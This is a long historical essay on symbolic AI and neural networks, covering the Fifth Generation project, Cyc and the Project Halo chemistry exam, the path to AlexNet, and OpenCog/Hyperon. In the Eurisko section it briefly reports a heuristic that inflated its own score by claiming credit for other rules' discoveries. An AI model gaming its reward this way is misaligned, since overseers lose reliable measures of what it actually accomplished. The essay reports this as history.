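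Opinions of the project when it ended depended on what people thought it was for. Haridi and Sundström called it very valuable and credited ICOT with solid progress in applying parallel computing to symbolic problems. Shapiro was less comfortable with the praise. At the evaluation workshop in June 1992, speaker after speaker from what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" urged MITI to keep ICOT going, and he compared the event to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two officials present. Fuchi told The New York Times, in a remark that San José State University reproduces, that critics had called the project too reckless at the start and that it now faced criticism from inside and outside Japan.

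The result is weaker evidence against symbolic AI than people sometimes suppose, because ICOT mostly built hardware, languages and an operating system. A machine that performs 200 million inferences a second still needs knowledge to infer from. ICOT never attempted to write down general knowledge on the scale that its vision required, but an American project, Cyc, did attempt this.

### AM, Eurisko and the case for common sense

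Japan's announcement alarmed its competitors. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's rules), warned in the widely read book *The Fifth Generation* that the United States would fall behind without a similar effort. American companies pooled their research in the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), led by Bobby Inman, a former senior official at the National Security Agency and the CIA. In 1984 MCC took on a project that Douglas Lenat, also of Stanford, expected to last ten years.

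Lenat had come to the idea through two programs that made discoveries at first but then stopped. He wrote AM (Automated Mathematician) for his doctorate in 1976. It began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding interesting new ones. One heuristic loosened conditions that were rarely true. Two lists chosen at random are hardly ever equal, so AM could loosen "equal" to "the same length", which is a step towards the idea of a number. AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored each by how promising it looked, and always worked on the one with the highest score.

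In this way AM arrived at the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lenat watched the runs and gave the concepts their familiar names. But eventually AM moved on to trivial arithmetic and ran out of high-scoring tasks.

One reason was that AM couldn't invent new heuristics. Another emerged in 1984, when critics complained that Lenat had described the program too vaguely for anyone to rebuild it. Lenat and John Seely Brown replied that AM had benefited from storing its concepts in Lisp, where a small change to a short mathematical function usually produces another meaningful one. So some of AM's success came from the choice of language, as with FlashFill and DreamCoder. When Lenat applied the same method to heuristics, small changes mostly produced nonsense.

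Lenat's next program, Eurisko, used a language designed for changing heuristics. Its best-known success came in 1981 in a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction game in which each player designs a fleet on a fixed budget. Most players brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, of which 75 were slow and heavily armoured and carried many small weapons. Eurisko won, and won again in 1982 under new rules. Lenat checked the program's work every morning, removing bad heuristics and adding others, and he gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the first victory.

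One of Eurisko's heuristics quickly earned nearly the highest possible score, and Lenat couldn't at first see why. It was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. Lenat had to put part of the program's code where Eurisko couldn't change it.

Eurisko eventually stopped producing new ideas too. Lenat concluded that people avoid this because they have a vast amount of everyday knowledge, which they can use to draw analogies when a subject's own rules no longer help. A doctor, for instance, might think of an infection as an army to surround. He also came to believe that a learner can only pick up things close to what it already knows. If so, someone has to enter common-sense knowledge into a program before it can learn much on its own.

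### How Cyc reasons

Lenat's 1985 plan for Cyc (from "encyclopedia") was to encode 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993, which he expected to take about 150 person-years. The team soon realised that the articles were the wrong target, because understanding them requires knowledge that no encyclopedia mentions. Lenat (1995) gave examples in *CYC*, a progress report: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

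The team writes such knowledge in CycL, a formal language based on logic. In a simplified version of it, the fact that Fred is having lunch might look like this:

```
(isa Lunch42 EatingEvent)
(performedBy Lunch42 Fred)
```

The lunch has a name of its own so that someone can later add where it took place or what Fred ate, without changing the original statements. The rule about being awake is another statement, in which the question marks show variables:

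```
(implies (and (isa ?E EatingEvent) (performedBy ?E ?X))
         (awakeDuring ?X ?E))
```

With Lunch42 in place of ?E and Fred in place of ?X, the rule implies that Fred is awake during lunch. If Cyc also contains the statement that nobody is awake and asleep at once, it follows that Fred is not asleep. The rule holds only by default, so a more specific statement about sleepwalkers, some of whom eat, can override it without making the whole system contradictory.

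Fred may well be asleep at three in the morning, so each statement also needs a context, which Cyc calls a microtheory. A microtheory might cover a particular afternoon, the beliefs of a religion or the plot of a novel, and two microtheories can contradict each other without harm. A microtheory can also inherit from more general ones, so the afternoon's microtheory can use the rule about eating without having its own copy. By 2010 there were more than 20,000 microtheories, some of them 50 levels down in the hierarchy, and even a trained specialist could need several minutes to decide where a new statement belonged.

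A general theorem prover could work out that Fred isn't asleep from the fact that he is awake, but it is very slow when it has millions of statements to try. Cycorp, the company that took over the project, therefore wrote specialised modules for common patterns. One handles only categories that exclude each other, so it can rule out "asleep" almost immediately if Fred is in the category "awake". Each module posts its results to a shared workspace, where the others can build on them. Cyc had two such modules in 1986, 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. By 2007 the developers had noticed that the system ran faster with its most general reasoner turned off, and in 2010 they turned that reasoner off permanently.

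A good general rule can also replace millions of specific ones. A biologist could enter 10,000 categories of living things and then tens of millions of rules like "no mouse is a moose", or enter the categories and a single rule that any two of them are separate unless one is known to contain the other. The minimum description length principle favours the same kind of saving, but here a person has to notice the pattern. Such savings also make the number of assertions a poor measure of how much a system like Cyc contains.

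### Forecasts and results

Lenat compared the project to priming a pump. People would enter knowledge by hand until Cyc had enough to understand ordinary text. After that it would learn mainly by reading, and later it would do its own experiments. In 1991 he and Feigenbaum set out the theory behind this and collected several rough estimates of how much knowledge Cyc would need, all of which came to about a million concepts. The computer scientist Alan Kay, for example, multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each. That year Lenat expected the switch to reading to come in 1994 or 1995, when Cyc had about 10 million facts.

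Yuxi Liu, in *Cyc* (2025), a long and hostile history of the project, traces how the forecasts changed.

| Date of forecast | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1991 | Cyc learns mainly by reading from about 1995 | In 1995 it had about a million hand-written axioms, a tenth of the number he had thought necessary |
| 1995 | Cyc starts learning by itself within ten years | In 2006, an automatic system for turning English sentences into CycL was right about half the time |
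| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, and everything humanity knows by 2011 | About 30 million assertions by 2022 |
| 2015 | The pump is 95 per cent primed | In 2023, people still checked every axiom by hand |

In 2016 Cyc had still not begun to learn by reading, but Lenat said it was essentially done and that most of what remained to add was specialist knowledge for fields such as finance or cancer medicine.

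According to the 1995 report, 100 person-years of work on Cyc had produced roughly 100,000 concepts and a million axioms. Liu puts the project's totals up to 2022 at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. By this count, each person-year yielded about 10,000 statements in the first decade and about 15,000 over the whole period. The rate should have risen much more if the early hand-coded knowledge had made further knowledge much easier to acquire. Liu estimates that the cost of each assertion fell about sevenfold after 2015, but suggests that this may be because a company's written rules are easier to formalise than common sense.

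### A chemistry exam for three knowledge bases

Outsiders have had few chances to compare Cyc with other systems. The best came from Project Halo, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company Vulcan set up as a first step towards a "Digital Aristotle" that could tutor students and help scientists. Its pilot began in 2002, and the results came out in 2004. Three teams took part: Cycorp; the research institute SRI International, with partners at Boeing and the University of Texas; and Ontoprise, a smaller company that started with no knowledge base.

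Each team had four months to encode 70 pages of a textbook for Advanced Placement chemistry, a college-level course taught in American high schools. Vulcan then gave them 100 new questions. Half were multiple choice and the rest had several parts, and some went beyond the syllabus. The systems could not read English, so the teams spent two weeks translating the questions into their own formal languages, and a committee checked that the translations did not add any help. Three chemistry professors graded the answers and the explanations separately.

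All three systems scored above 40 per cent for correctness with most graders. That equals about a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, close to the average human score of 2.82 and enough for course credit at many universities. The scores were better than Vulcan expected, because it had deliberately set a test that it thought might expose the technology's weaknesses.

The result was disappointing for Cyc. SRI came first, Ontoprise a close second and Cycorp a close third. Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times as large as the others, but nobody could find any measurable advantage from the extra knowledge. Cycorp led slightly on the quantitative questions, but SRI was clearly ahead on the free-form section, some of which needed common sense. Cycorp's system also took more than 12 hours to finish, compared with five for SRI's and two for Ontoprise's. Some of its explanations ran to over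 16 pages, with the chemistry buried among trivial steps.

Cycorp was at some disadvantage, because chemistry problems require little everyday knowledge and four months left little time to connect the new material to the old. It also lost marks on multiple-choice questions because when it couldn't prove one answer right, it tried to rule out the others and sometimes returned several letters. But Lenat's main argument was that broad knowledge would make it easier to add specialist knowledge, and in this test a company that started from scratch did slightly better.

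All three systems failed some questions that a beginner would find easy. One was how the 3 in HNO₃ differs from a 3 written in front of it. The first is the number of oxygen atoms in a molecule, and the second is the number of molecules. The systems used this notation throughout the exam and had enough information to work out the difference, but nobody had given them a method for comparing two things and describing how they differ.

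The organisers estimated that encoding cost about $10,000 a page, or $700,000 for each team's 70 pages. At that price, encoding a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million, and someone would have to revise the encoding for each new edition. *Project Halo Update* describes Vulcan's next system, AURA, which let experts in physics, chemistry and biology enter knowledge themselves. AURA removed one expensive specialist from the process, but people still had to enter all the knowledge.

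### The case for Cyc

Cyc found customers and has supported a company for three decades. Lenat moved the project from MCC to Cycorp in 1995, and said it was profitable, free of debt and largely owned by its staff. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the organisations that turned to Cyc, for purposes including preventing terrorism and detecting insider trading. Between 2004 and 2008 Cycorp ran a terrorism database for the American government, with more than 200,000 assertions about people, groups and attacks. An intelligence specialist with a little training could add up to 100 assertions an hour.

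The Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to find patients for medical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives a sample request, "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation). The system was supposed to return the right patients and the reasoning for each. According to Lenat, the project needed 120,000 new assertions, about half a per cent of the knowledge base, and 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already there. If that is right, it is the best evidence for his idea that general knowledge helps in a specialist field, but it comes from Cyc's own founder, and Halo suggests the opposite.

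Other researchers also adopted some of Cyc's methods. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later became a Google Fellow, told Stanford Magazine that techniques rooted in Cyc, such as its ways of representing context and reasoning at large scale, have affected most people's lives.

Shortly before Lenat died in August 2023, he and Gary Marcus published a paper proposing to combine Cyc with language models so that each could make up for the other's main weakness. Language models are fluent but often wrong, and they can't reliably show how they reached an answer. Cyc can give every step of its reasoning but has trouble with ordinary English, which Lenat and Marcus admitted ChatGPT often understood better. A language model could translate a question or a document into CycL, and Cyc could then check it against what it already contains, work out what follows and give its reasons.

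This is a sensible division of labour, similar to AlphaGeometry's, but it depends on accurate translation. If the language model mistranslates a sentence into CycL, Cyc will draw valid inferences from a false statement. A person can check the CycL version, but that brings back the slow work the language model was supposed to remove.

### The case against

Liu finds an inconsistency in the proposal. Lenat had long argued, correctly, that understanding language takes common sense. In "the ink is in the pen" and "the sheep is in the pen", only knowledge of the world shows that the first pen is for writing and the second for animals. He had also argued that no system could acquire common sense just by training on data. But a neural network that can translate both sentences into CycL must have acquired the relevant common sense without hand-written rules. One could reply that language models'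 common sense is patchy and unreliable, and that Cyc is there to catch the errors. Even so, the proposal is a large retreat from the view that learning is impossible until people have entered the basics.

Liu's other main complaint is that there is so little evidence of Cyc's special abilities. All the commercial uses Liu could find relied on standard methods for expert systems, database integration and information retrieval, which companies like IBM and Oracle also sell. Former employees wrote online that much of what looked like common-sense reasoning in customer projects came from algorithms that programmers had written by hand for those projects. The comments are anonymous but fit the public record. In the published literature, Liu found only four examples of English sentences that Cycorp's software had translated into CycL, all of them simple.

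Sympathetic observers, including Marcus and Ernest Davis of New York University, had said much the same. In 2015 the two complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could and couldn't do. Lenat's secrecy made this worse. He never released the code of AM or Eurisko, and Cycorp took most of its technical documentation offline around 2016. Some of the secrecy was ordinary commercial caution, but it meant that the strongest claims for Cyc came from people who were selling it.

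Cyc is probably the purest example of the approach Sutton criticises in "The Bitter Lesson", because its whole method was to put in what people know. Cyc's developers expected that hand-entered rules would eventually let the machine take over the job of adding knowledge, and that didn't happen. This doesn't show that explicit rules are useless, and the Cleveland Clinic presumably had good reasons to want answers it could check. Ndea avoids entering the rules by hand, but it would still have to fill its own knowledge base somehow.

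### Cycorp without Lenat

Cycorp has continued to sell software to businesses since its founder's death. It offered a free version of Cyc from 2001 to 2017 and ended its edition for researchers around 2019. According to Liu, commercial work had funded the company entirely since 2016, and in 2025 it was still advertising Cyc as the logical counterpart to neural networks. Liu wrote to the company to ask how large the knowledge base was, who now ran the company and whether it had tried Cyc on any public benchmark, but got no reply.

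## Neural networks before 2012: a neglected programme that succeeded

Cyc and the Fifth Generation project had steady funding throughout the 1980s. Neural networks had much less for most of their history, yet they became the dominant approach. Advocates of program synthesis find this encouraging. The Decoder reported that at Ndea's launch, the team compared program synthesis to deep learning in 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet image recognition contest by such a wide margin that most of the field changed course.

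### The perceptron and its critics

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built the perceptron, a neural network with one layer of adjustable connections. The US Office of Naval Research funded the work. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt trained it with a simple procedure that corrected the weights after each mistake.

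Some tasks are impossible for a perceptron whatever its weights, such as outputting 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Either input alone must push the sum above the threshold t, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. When both inputs are 0, the sum is 0 and the output must be 0, so t ≥ 0. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, so the perceptron also outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved more general limits of this kind in *Perceptrons* (1969).

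A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output subtracts the second from the first. But nobody had a good way to train the extra layer. Minsky and Papert had no proof that such networks would fail, only what they called "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". Many researchers nevertheless took the book as proof that the whole approach was hopeless.

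The field was already in trouble by then, according to *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a thesis that draws on interviews with the people involved. A group at Stanford Research Institute had given up neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966. Bernard Widrow of Stanford University had moved on to antennas and telephone systems. Rosenblatt carried on, but an official at the Office of Naval Research recalled that the office had only $40,000 or $50,000 to offer, while the Pentagon's research agency ARPA (later DARPA) could pay hundreds of thousands or millions. ARPA had chosen symbolic AI. A Cornell colleague remembered Rosenblatt having much larger grants, which "melted like summer snow" within a few years. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

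Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the official verdict on neural networks came from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own system for allocating money and authority. He had reached much the same view in his earlier thesis, two decades before ImageNet, so he was not just siding with the eventual winners. But the thesis goes too far in claiming that nothing made Minsky and Papert's case intrinsically stronger. Researchers had tried and failed for years to train networks with several layers. Two former officials at the Office of Naval Research also doubted that more money would have made much difference at the time, though they had an interest in thinking so.

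### A boom and a second decline

A few people kept working on neural networks in the 1970s, mostly on questions from neuroscience and psychology. The revival came in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to train every layer at once. Backpropagation calculates how the error depends on the last layer, uses that result to do the same for the layer before, and continues back to the inputs, so that gradient descent can adjust all the weights. It requires units whose output rises smoothly. A perceptron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect and gives no slope to follow.

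The number of neural network researchers grew from about 200 in 1986 to 1,200 in 1988, according to a survey that Olazaran cites. Widrow heard a speaker at a 1986 conference mention work that Widrow had done in 1963. Nobody there recognised him, so he raised his hand and introduced himself.

In 1988 a DARPA study led to a proposal for an eight-year, $390 million neural network programme. The agency approved $33 million over 28 months. Its deputy director of research called this a gamble on the belief that "large neural nets on large problems will show large performance", and admitted that the theory was too weak to support that belief. The same belief is roughly the modern case for scaling, and most people did not accept it until 2012.

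By the late 1990s neural networks were out of fashion again. Networks with many layers were hard to train, and newer methods with tidier mathematics did about as well on the small datasets of the time. Yoshua Bengio, who ran a lab in Montreal, said in a remark quoted by Deep Dojo that he had to "twist my students' arms" to get them to work on neural networks, because they feared that journals and conferences would reject their papers. Hinton's lab in Toronto had about ten students in the early 2000s, according to Toronto Life, and there were few jobs for them.

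### CIFAR and the 2012 contest

In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) agreed to fund a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years. Its early members included Bengio, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). The budget was about $10 million over ten years, while Japan's Fifth Generation project had spent roughly 40 times as much in the same length of time.

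The money mainly kept a scattered group in touch. Members met unofficially before a conference in Vancouver each year to discuss unpublished ideas, and Hinton told the University of Toronto that nobody had to waste time explaining the basics. In 2005 the programme also started a summer school, which had 28 participants in its first year. Sandusky was writing for CIFAR, which has an interest in claiming some credit, but the claim seems fair because without the programme, fewer people would have been ready to use better data and hardware when they arrived.

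The breakthrough in neural networks needed two other unpopular projects, both from outside neural network research, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. One was ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that attracted little attention when it came out in 2009. The other was CUDA, Nvidia's 2006 software that let graphics chips do other kinds of computing.

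The annual ImageNet contest gave each team about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A system had five guesses for each test photograph, and missing with all five counted as an error. The winning error rate was 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. In 2012 Hinton and his Toronto students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever won with 15.3 per cent. The second-best entry had 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so the rival methods had apparently stalled. Their network, AlexNet, had 60 million parameters and took five or six days to train on two graphics cards made for video games.

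### What neural networks already had

Neural networks had practical uses for years before AlexNet surprised most of the field. In 1998 LeCun, Bengio and two colleagues reported that a commercial system using their network was reading several million cheques a day. A bank could use the system without having a view on whether neural networks were the way to build intelligence.

The cheque-reading research also showed that the training method worked better with more data. LeCun's team trained a network on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 handwritten digits, and each increase made it more accurate. Adding 540,000 artificially distorted copies reduced the error rate from 0.95 to 0.8 per cent. The team achieved these gains by supplying more examples, without writing new rules for reading digits, and the same approach later worked for photographs.

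Shared tests made such progress hard to dismiss. A reviewer could reject a paper because neural networks were unfashionable, but contest organisers judged entries only by their errors. The handwritten digits became a standard benchmark called MNIST, and ImageNet provided a much larger one.

### The hardware lottery

Neural networks got suitable hardware partly by luck. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is neural networks, which lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, which Hooker traces back to 1963, but they lacked suitable machines.

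A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 units needs a million multiplications. None of them depends on the result of another, so a chip with enough circuits could do them all at once. An ordinary processor does only a few at a time and can fetch the numbers from memory only at a limited rate. Hinton and others were already arguing for highly parallel machines in the early 1980s, but there were too few buyers to pay for developing them. Gamers eventually paid for the development of graphics chips, which happened to suit neural networks well because drawing a scene also takes huge numbers of simple, independent calculations. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project, which used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, with a paper a year later that did the same job with two cores and four graphics chips.

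Symbolic AI was luckier in its early software. Its researchers worked in Lisp and Prolog, which made logical rules easy to write and neural networks awkward. Popular software for neural networks, such as Chollet's Keras, came much later. Chollet therefore helped build the advantage that his new lab now has to overcome.

Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The Fifth Generation project is a difficult case for her argument, because it built fast machines specifically for logic programming and still didn't produce the intelligent systems it had promised. Neural networks benefited so much from suitable hardware because they already had a training method that could use it.

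### How well program synthesis fits the comparison

Program synthesis has working applications, such as FlashFill, which has filled in Excel columns for years. It also has good shared tests, and Chollet built the best-known ones, the ARC tests, himself. In 2012 neural networks were the neglected method, and they beat the established ones on a test that everyone accepted. Program synthesis has not done the same on the ARC tests, where neural networks, now the established method, won. The winning systems often worked by writing programs, but that gives investors little reason to back a laboratory that wants to replace neural networks.

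The biggest gap is in training. By the time AlexNet won, researchers had had backpropagation for 26 years, and LeCun had shown in the 1990s that neural networks trained with it kept improving with more data. DreamCoder also improves with practice, but nobody has shown that a program learner keeps improving as the data grow a thousandfold and the programs get longer. Ndea hopes to fill this gap with symbolic descent. A fairer comparison is therefore with neural networks in about 1985, when researchers had a promising kind of model and a few successes but no widely known way to train the hidden layers. In both cases, the missing piece is a gradient to follow. This comparison is still quite hopeful, but a backer in 1985 would have waited 27 years for AlexNet's win and had no way of knowing that a good training method was about to appear.

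A graphics chip is fast when it carries out the same instruction on many numbers at once. Candidate programs do different things, so a chip that runs 32 of them side by side may have to take their instructions one after another and lose most of its speed. Hooker describes a similar problem with capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition that Hinton helped develop. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips designed for standard neural networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for transformers, the networks behind most language models, could lead researchers to neglect other designs that might be better in the long run. A small lab can't easily design its own chip, because Hooker puts the cost at $30–80 million, which could be more than Ndea has raised.

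Unsuitable hardware is a weak explanation for program search's lack of success. Program search runs well on ordinary processors, which are cheap and plentiful, and the candidate programs are easy to divide among them, but faster machines help it little. Neural network researchers in the 1980s could reasonably say that they were waiting for faster computers. Terrence Sejnowski, one of Hinton's collaborators, estimated in 1987 that computing power comparable to the brain's would cost $3 million by about 2015. Ndea is waiting for a new idea, and there is no comparable trend for estimating when it will come.

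### One success is not a success rate

People remember neural networks as a neglected programme because they eventually succeeded. Suppose ten neglected research programmes have had a famous comeback. The success rate would be 50 per cent if there were 20 neglected programmes in all, but only 1 per cent if there were 1,000. The ten famous stories would be the same in both cases, so an investor can't use them to estimate that rate.

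To estimate how often minority approaches succeed, a historian would have to list those of, for example, 1980 without regard to their later results, and then follow them all. The rate would also depend on the deadline. Neural networks would have counted as a failure in 1975, a success in 1988 and a failure again in 2002. Chollet's estimate of a 10 to 15 per cent chance may be reasonable, but the history of deep learning neither supports nor contradicts it.

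The history shows that decades of low status are weak evidence that an idea is wrong. It is much less useful to a funder choosing which unpopular idea to support. Marvin Denicoff, an Office of Naval Research official whom Olazaran interviewed, said he had often heard researchers insist they would have succeeded with another year, or "just one more million dollars".

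## OpenCog and Hyperon: a symbolic route pursued under the name AGI

Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician, has spent about thirty years on a research programme that remains neglected. He began it at Webmind, a company of the late 1990s, and continued it at Novamente, in the open-source project OpenCog from 2008 and at SingularityNET from 2017. The current software, Hyperon, reasons over a store of explicit statements, as Cyc does. But Goertzel always thought it absurd to type in all the knowledge by hand, and wanted a machine that would learn most of it, using several methods at once.

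### From Webmind to the AGI conference

*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) tells much of the history in Goertzel's own words. At Webmind he hoped to run huge numbers of pattern-recognising agents across the internet. He says the networks and computers of the time weren't good enough, and the company ran out of money in 2001 after the dotcom crash. Novamente kept the philosophy but had a few processes take turns working on one central graph, which suits ordinary computers better than many independent agents. Novamente produced research papers and a few practical systems for language processing and signal analysis, and in 2008 its team released much of the code as OpenCog.

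This group did much to spread the term "artificial general intelligence". Mark Gubrud, a physicist, had used it in a 1997 paper on military technology that few AI researchers noticed. Some years later Shane Legg, a former Webmind employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it to Goertzel as the title for a collection of essays, which Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. Goertzel also helped organise a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and the conference that grew out of it has met every year since 2008.

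Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) says the term was once confined to technical papers and its meaning has since shifted. The companies that made it famous build scaled neural networks, so Goertzel's term has spread much further than his methods. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) lists his posts at nine organisations, including chair of the AGI Society, which runs the AGI conference.

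### A shared graph of uncertain statements

All of Goertzel's systems since Novamente have kept their knowledge in a graph called the Atomspace. Its nodes stand for things or concepts, such as "student" or "Bob", and its links state relations between them, such as "students are cyclists". Nodes and links can have types and numerical weights. A link can also point to another link, so the graph can store "Ann doubts that Bob cycles" by connecting Ann to the statement "Bob cycles".

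The weights matter because most everyday statements are only partly true. OpenCog's reasoner, Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), attaches two numbers to each statement. The first, strength, is roughly how often the statement holds. Suppose the Atomspace contains these made-up facts about a town:

- 90 per cent of the chess club's members are students.
- 70 per cent of students cycle.
- 20 per cent of the town's people are students.
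- 30 per cent of the town's people cycle.

PLN can estimate how many of the club's members cycle. Students who cycle make up 14 per cent of the town (0.2 × 0.7), which leaves 16 per cent who cycle but aren't students. Non-students are 80 per cent of the town, so a fifth of them cycle. The estimate for the club is then:

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65

This assumes that students in the club cycle as often as other students. If the club meets at the top of a steep hill, the answer may be badly wrong, and you couldn't tell from the four statements.

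The second number, confidence, depends on the amount of evidence. A common formula is n/(n + k), where n is the number of observations and k is a constant. If k is 10, a strength based on 10 people has a confidence of 0.5, and one based on 90 people has a confidence of 0.9.

Several other processes work on the same graph. One evolves small programs, much as AlexNot does, and another looks for surprising patterns. A third, the Economic Attention Network (ECAN), gives each item an importance score. The score rises when the item proves useful ("wages") and falls while the item holds the system's attention ("rent"). Some of an item's importance also spreads to related items.

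Goertzel's central claim is that these processes can help one another when one gets stuck, which he calls "cognitive synergy". For example, PLN might have thousands of loosely relevant statements to consider when predicting whether Bob will cycle tomorrow. ECAN could direct it to the few about weather. If no rule connects weather with cycling, the evolutionary learner could use Bob's past journeys to derive a small program, such as "cycles if it is dry and above 5 degrees", which PLN could then use as another statement. Goertzel argues in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) that this kind of cooperation depends on a common representation that every process can read.

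### Two tests of cognitive synergy

OpenCog's researchers tested one such partnership on two problems that other researchers had already used for Markov logic, a rival method. In the first, a system uses facts about who smokes and who is friends with whom to estimate each person's chance of getting cancer. *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation* (Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues, 2014) reports that PLN gave Edward a 0.62 chance of cancer, compared with 0.75 from Markov logic, and Anna 0.50, compared with 0.65. Both methods gave Frank 0.45.

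The second problem was to sort research papers into categories using their authors and citations. Human raters agree with one another on 72 per cent of the papers, and simple statistics and Markov logic both reach about 66 per cent. Harrigan and colleagues gave no accuracy figure for PLN. They found ECAN's guidance "not of much use" to the reasoner on both problems, and suspected that the problems contained too little irrelevant information for attention to matter.

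Two years later, *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation* (Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues, 2016) tested that explanation by adding made-up smokers and friends to the first problem as noise. Whenever PLN reached a surprising conclusion, the system raised the importance of the items involved, and PLN favoured important items when choosing its next step. Without ECAN, PLN failed to reach the right conclusions when there was appreciable noise. With ECAN, the time needed stayed within about the same range as the noise increased.

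The team limited the system's focus to 30 items, which reduces the number of combinations to try. If any two statements might combine, 1,000 statements make 499,500 possible pairs, while 30 make only 435. The gain depends on having the right 30, and ECAN was able to find them in this experiment.

There is evidence that one part of OpenCog can help another, but it comes from a toy problem that the researchers altered to suit their hypothesis, and they adjusted ECAN during the experiments. They also compared the guided reasoner with an unguided one. A fairer comparison would have been with a simple filter, such as one that ignores everybody with no link to Edward or his friends. Critics can fairly say that no standard test has shown OpenCog's parts helping one another. Cycorp, by contrast, took part in Project Halo, where outsiders set and marked the exam.

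### MeTTa, a language for programs that rewrite themselves

By about 2020, OpenCog was too slow and too hard to use. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov had connected it to Torch, a neural network library, but OpenCog ran far more slowly than the networks. The team decided to rebuild almost everything as Hyperon, with a new programming language, MeTTa.

A MeTTa program is itself a set of statements in the Atomspace. The system can therefore search and edit its own program in the same way as any other knowledge. Here is a small example about bus fares:

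```
(= (fare child) 2)
(= (fare adult) 4)
! (fare child)
! (match &self (= (fare $who) 4) $who)
! (remove-atom &self (= (fare child) 2))
! (add-atom &self (= (fare child) 3))
! (fare child)
```

The first two lines store rules. An exclamation mark makes the computer run a line immediately. The third line returns 2. The fourth searches the program for the passenger whose fare is 4 and returns "adult". The next two lines delete one of the program's own rules and insert another, so the last line returns 3.

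An ordinary program could do this by keeping its fares in a table. But MeTTa can also store rules of reasoning in the same form, so Hyperon could in principle examine and replace the rules it uses to draw conclusions. Potapov argues that this requires a new language, because a system can't reason this way about parts of itself written in Python.

So much freedom also makes mistakes easy. Adam Vandervorst, another developer, gives the example of a programmer who used a comma to mean a pair of items. The team later gave the comma a special meaning inside searches, which broke the programmer's code.

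The harder problem is knowing which changes are improvements. Eurisko could also change its own rules, and Lenat had to remove the bad ones every morning. Nil Geisweiller, who leads the work on PLN, reasons about this using a theoretical machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the new version is better. Such proofs are extremely hard to find, so he suggests starting with easy changes, such as adjusting one setting, and learning from those how to prove harder ones. This may work, but it is program search again, with the same explosion of possibilities.

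Goertzel had once decided that inventing a programming language was "a temptation that the serious AGI researcher should probably resist", because people who gave in to it could find thirty years later that they had done little else. He thinks Hyperon is different because the team had already built several prototypes and knew what it needed.

### Virtual dogs, robots and long-lived flies

OpenCog's early projects mostly involved characters in virtual worlds. Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues (2009) list an interface to OpenSim, an open-source virtual world, among OpenCog's components, and the team built a virtual dog that played fetch and responded to ordinary language. Goertzel later became chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Sophia (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Ben Goertzel*, 2020). OpenCog's developers wrote software for Sophia and another Hanson robot, Eva. Other versions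 of the code were used in financial trading, genomics and predicting medical risks from doctors' notes.

In June 2024 OpenCog described these projects as "side quests" and listed the robot code, the attention system and the old version of PLN among its abandoned components. It said they had been "educational and fun", but that the commercial projects "don't pay the bills". The original code repository already carried a notice, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, that it was obsolete as of 2021. Linas Vepstas and others still maintain the old Atomspace, separately from Hyperon.

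The published goals were much higher. In 2014, Harrigan and colleagues described the medium-term goal as building systems that could function broadly like young children in a virtual or robotic preschool. In 2023, Goertzel and colleagues wrote that Hyperon lacked many aspects of intelligence seen in ordinary one-year-olds. The comparison is a little harsh because they had just started again with new software, though they did so because the old system had failed to scale.

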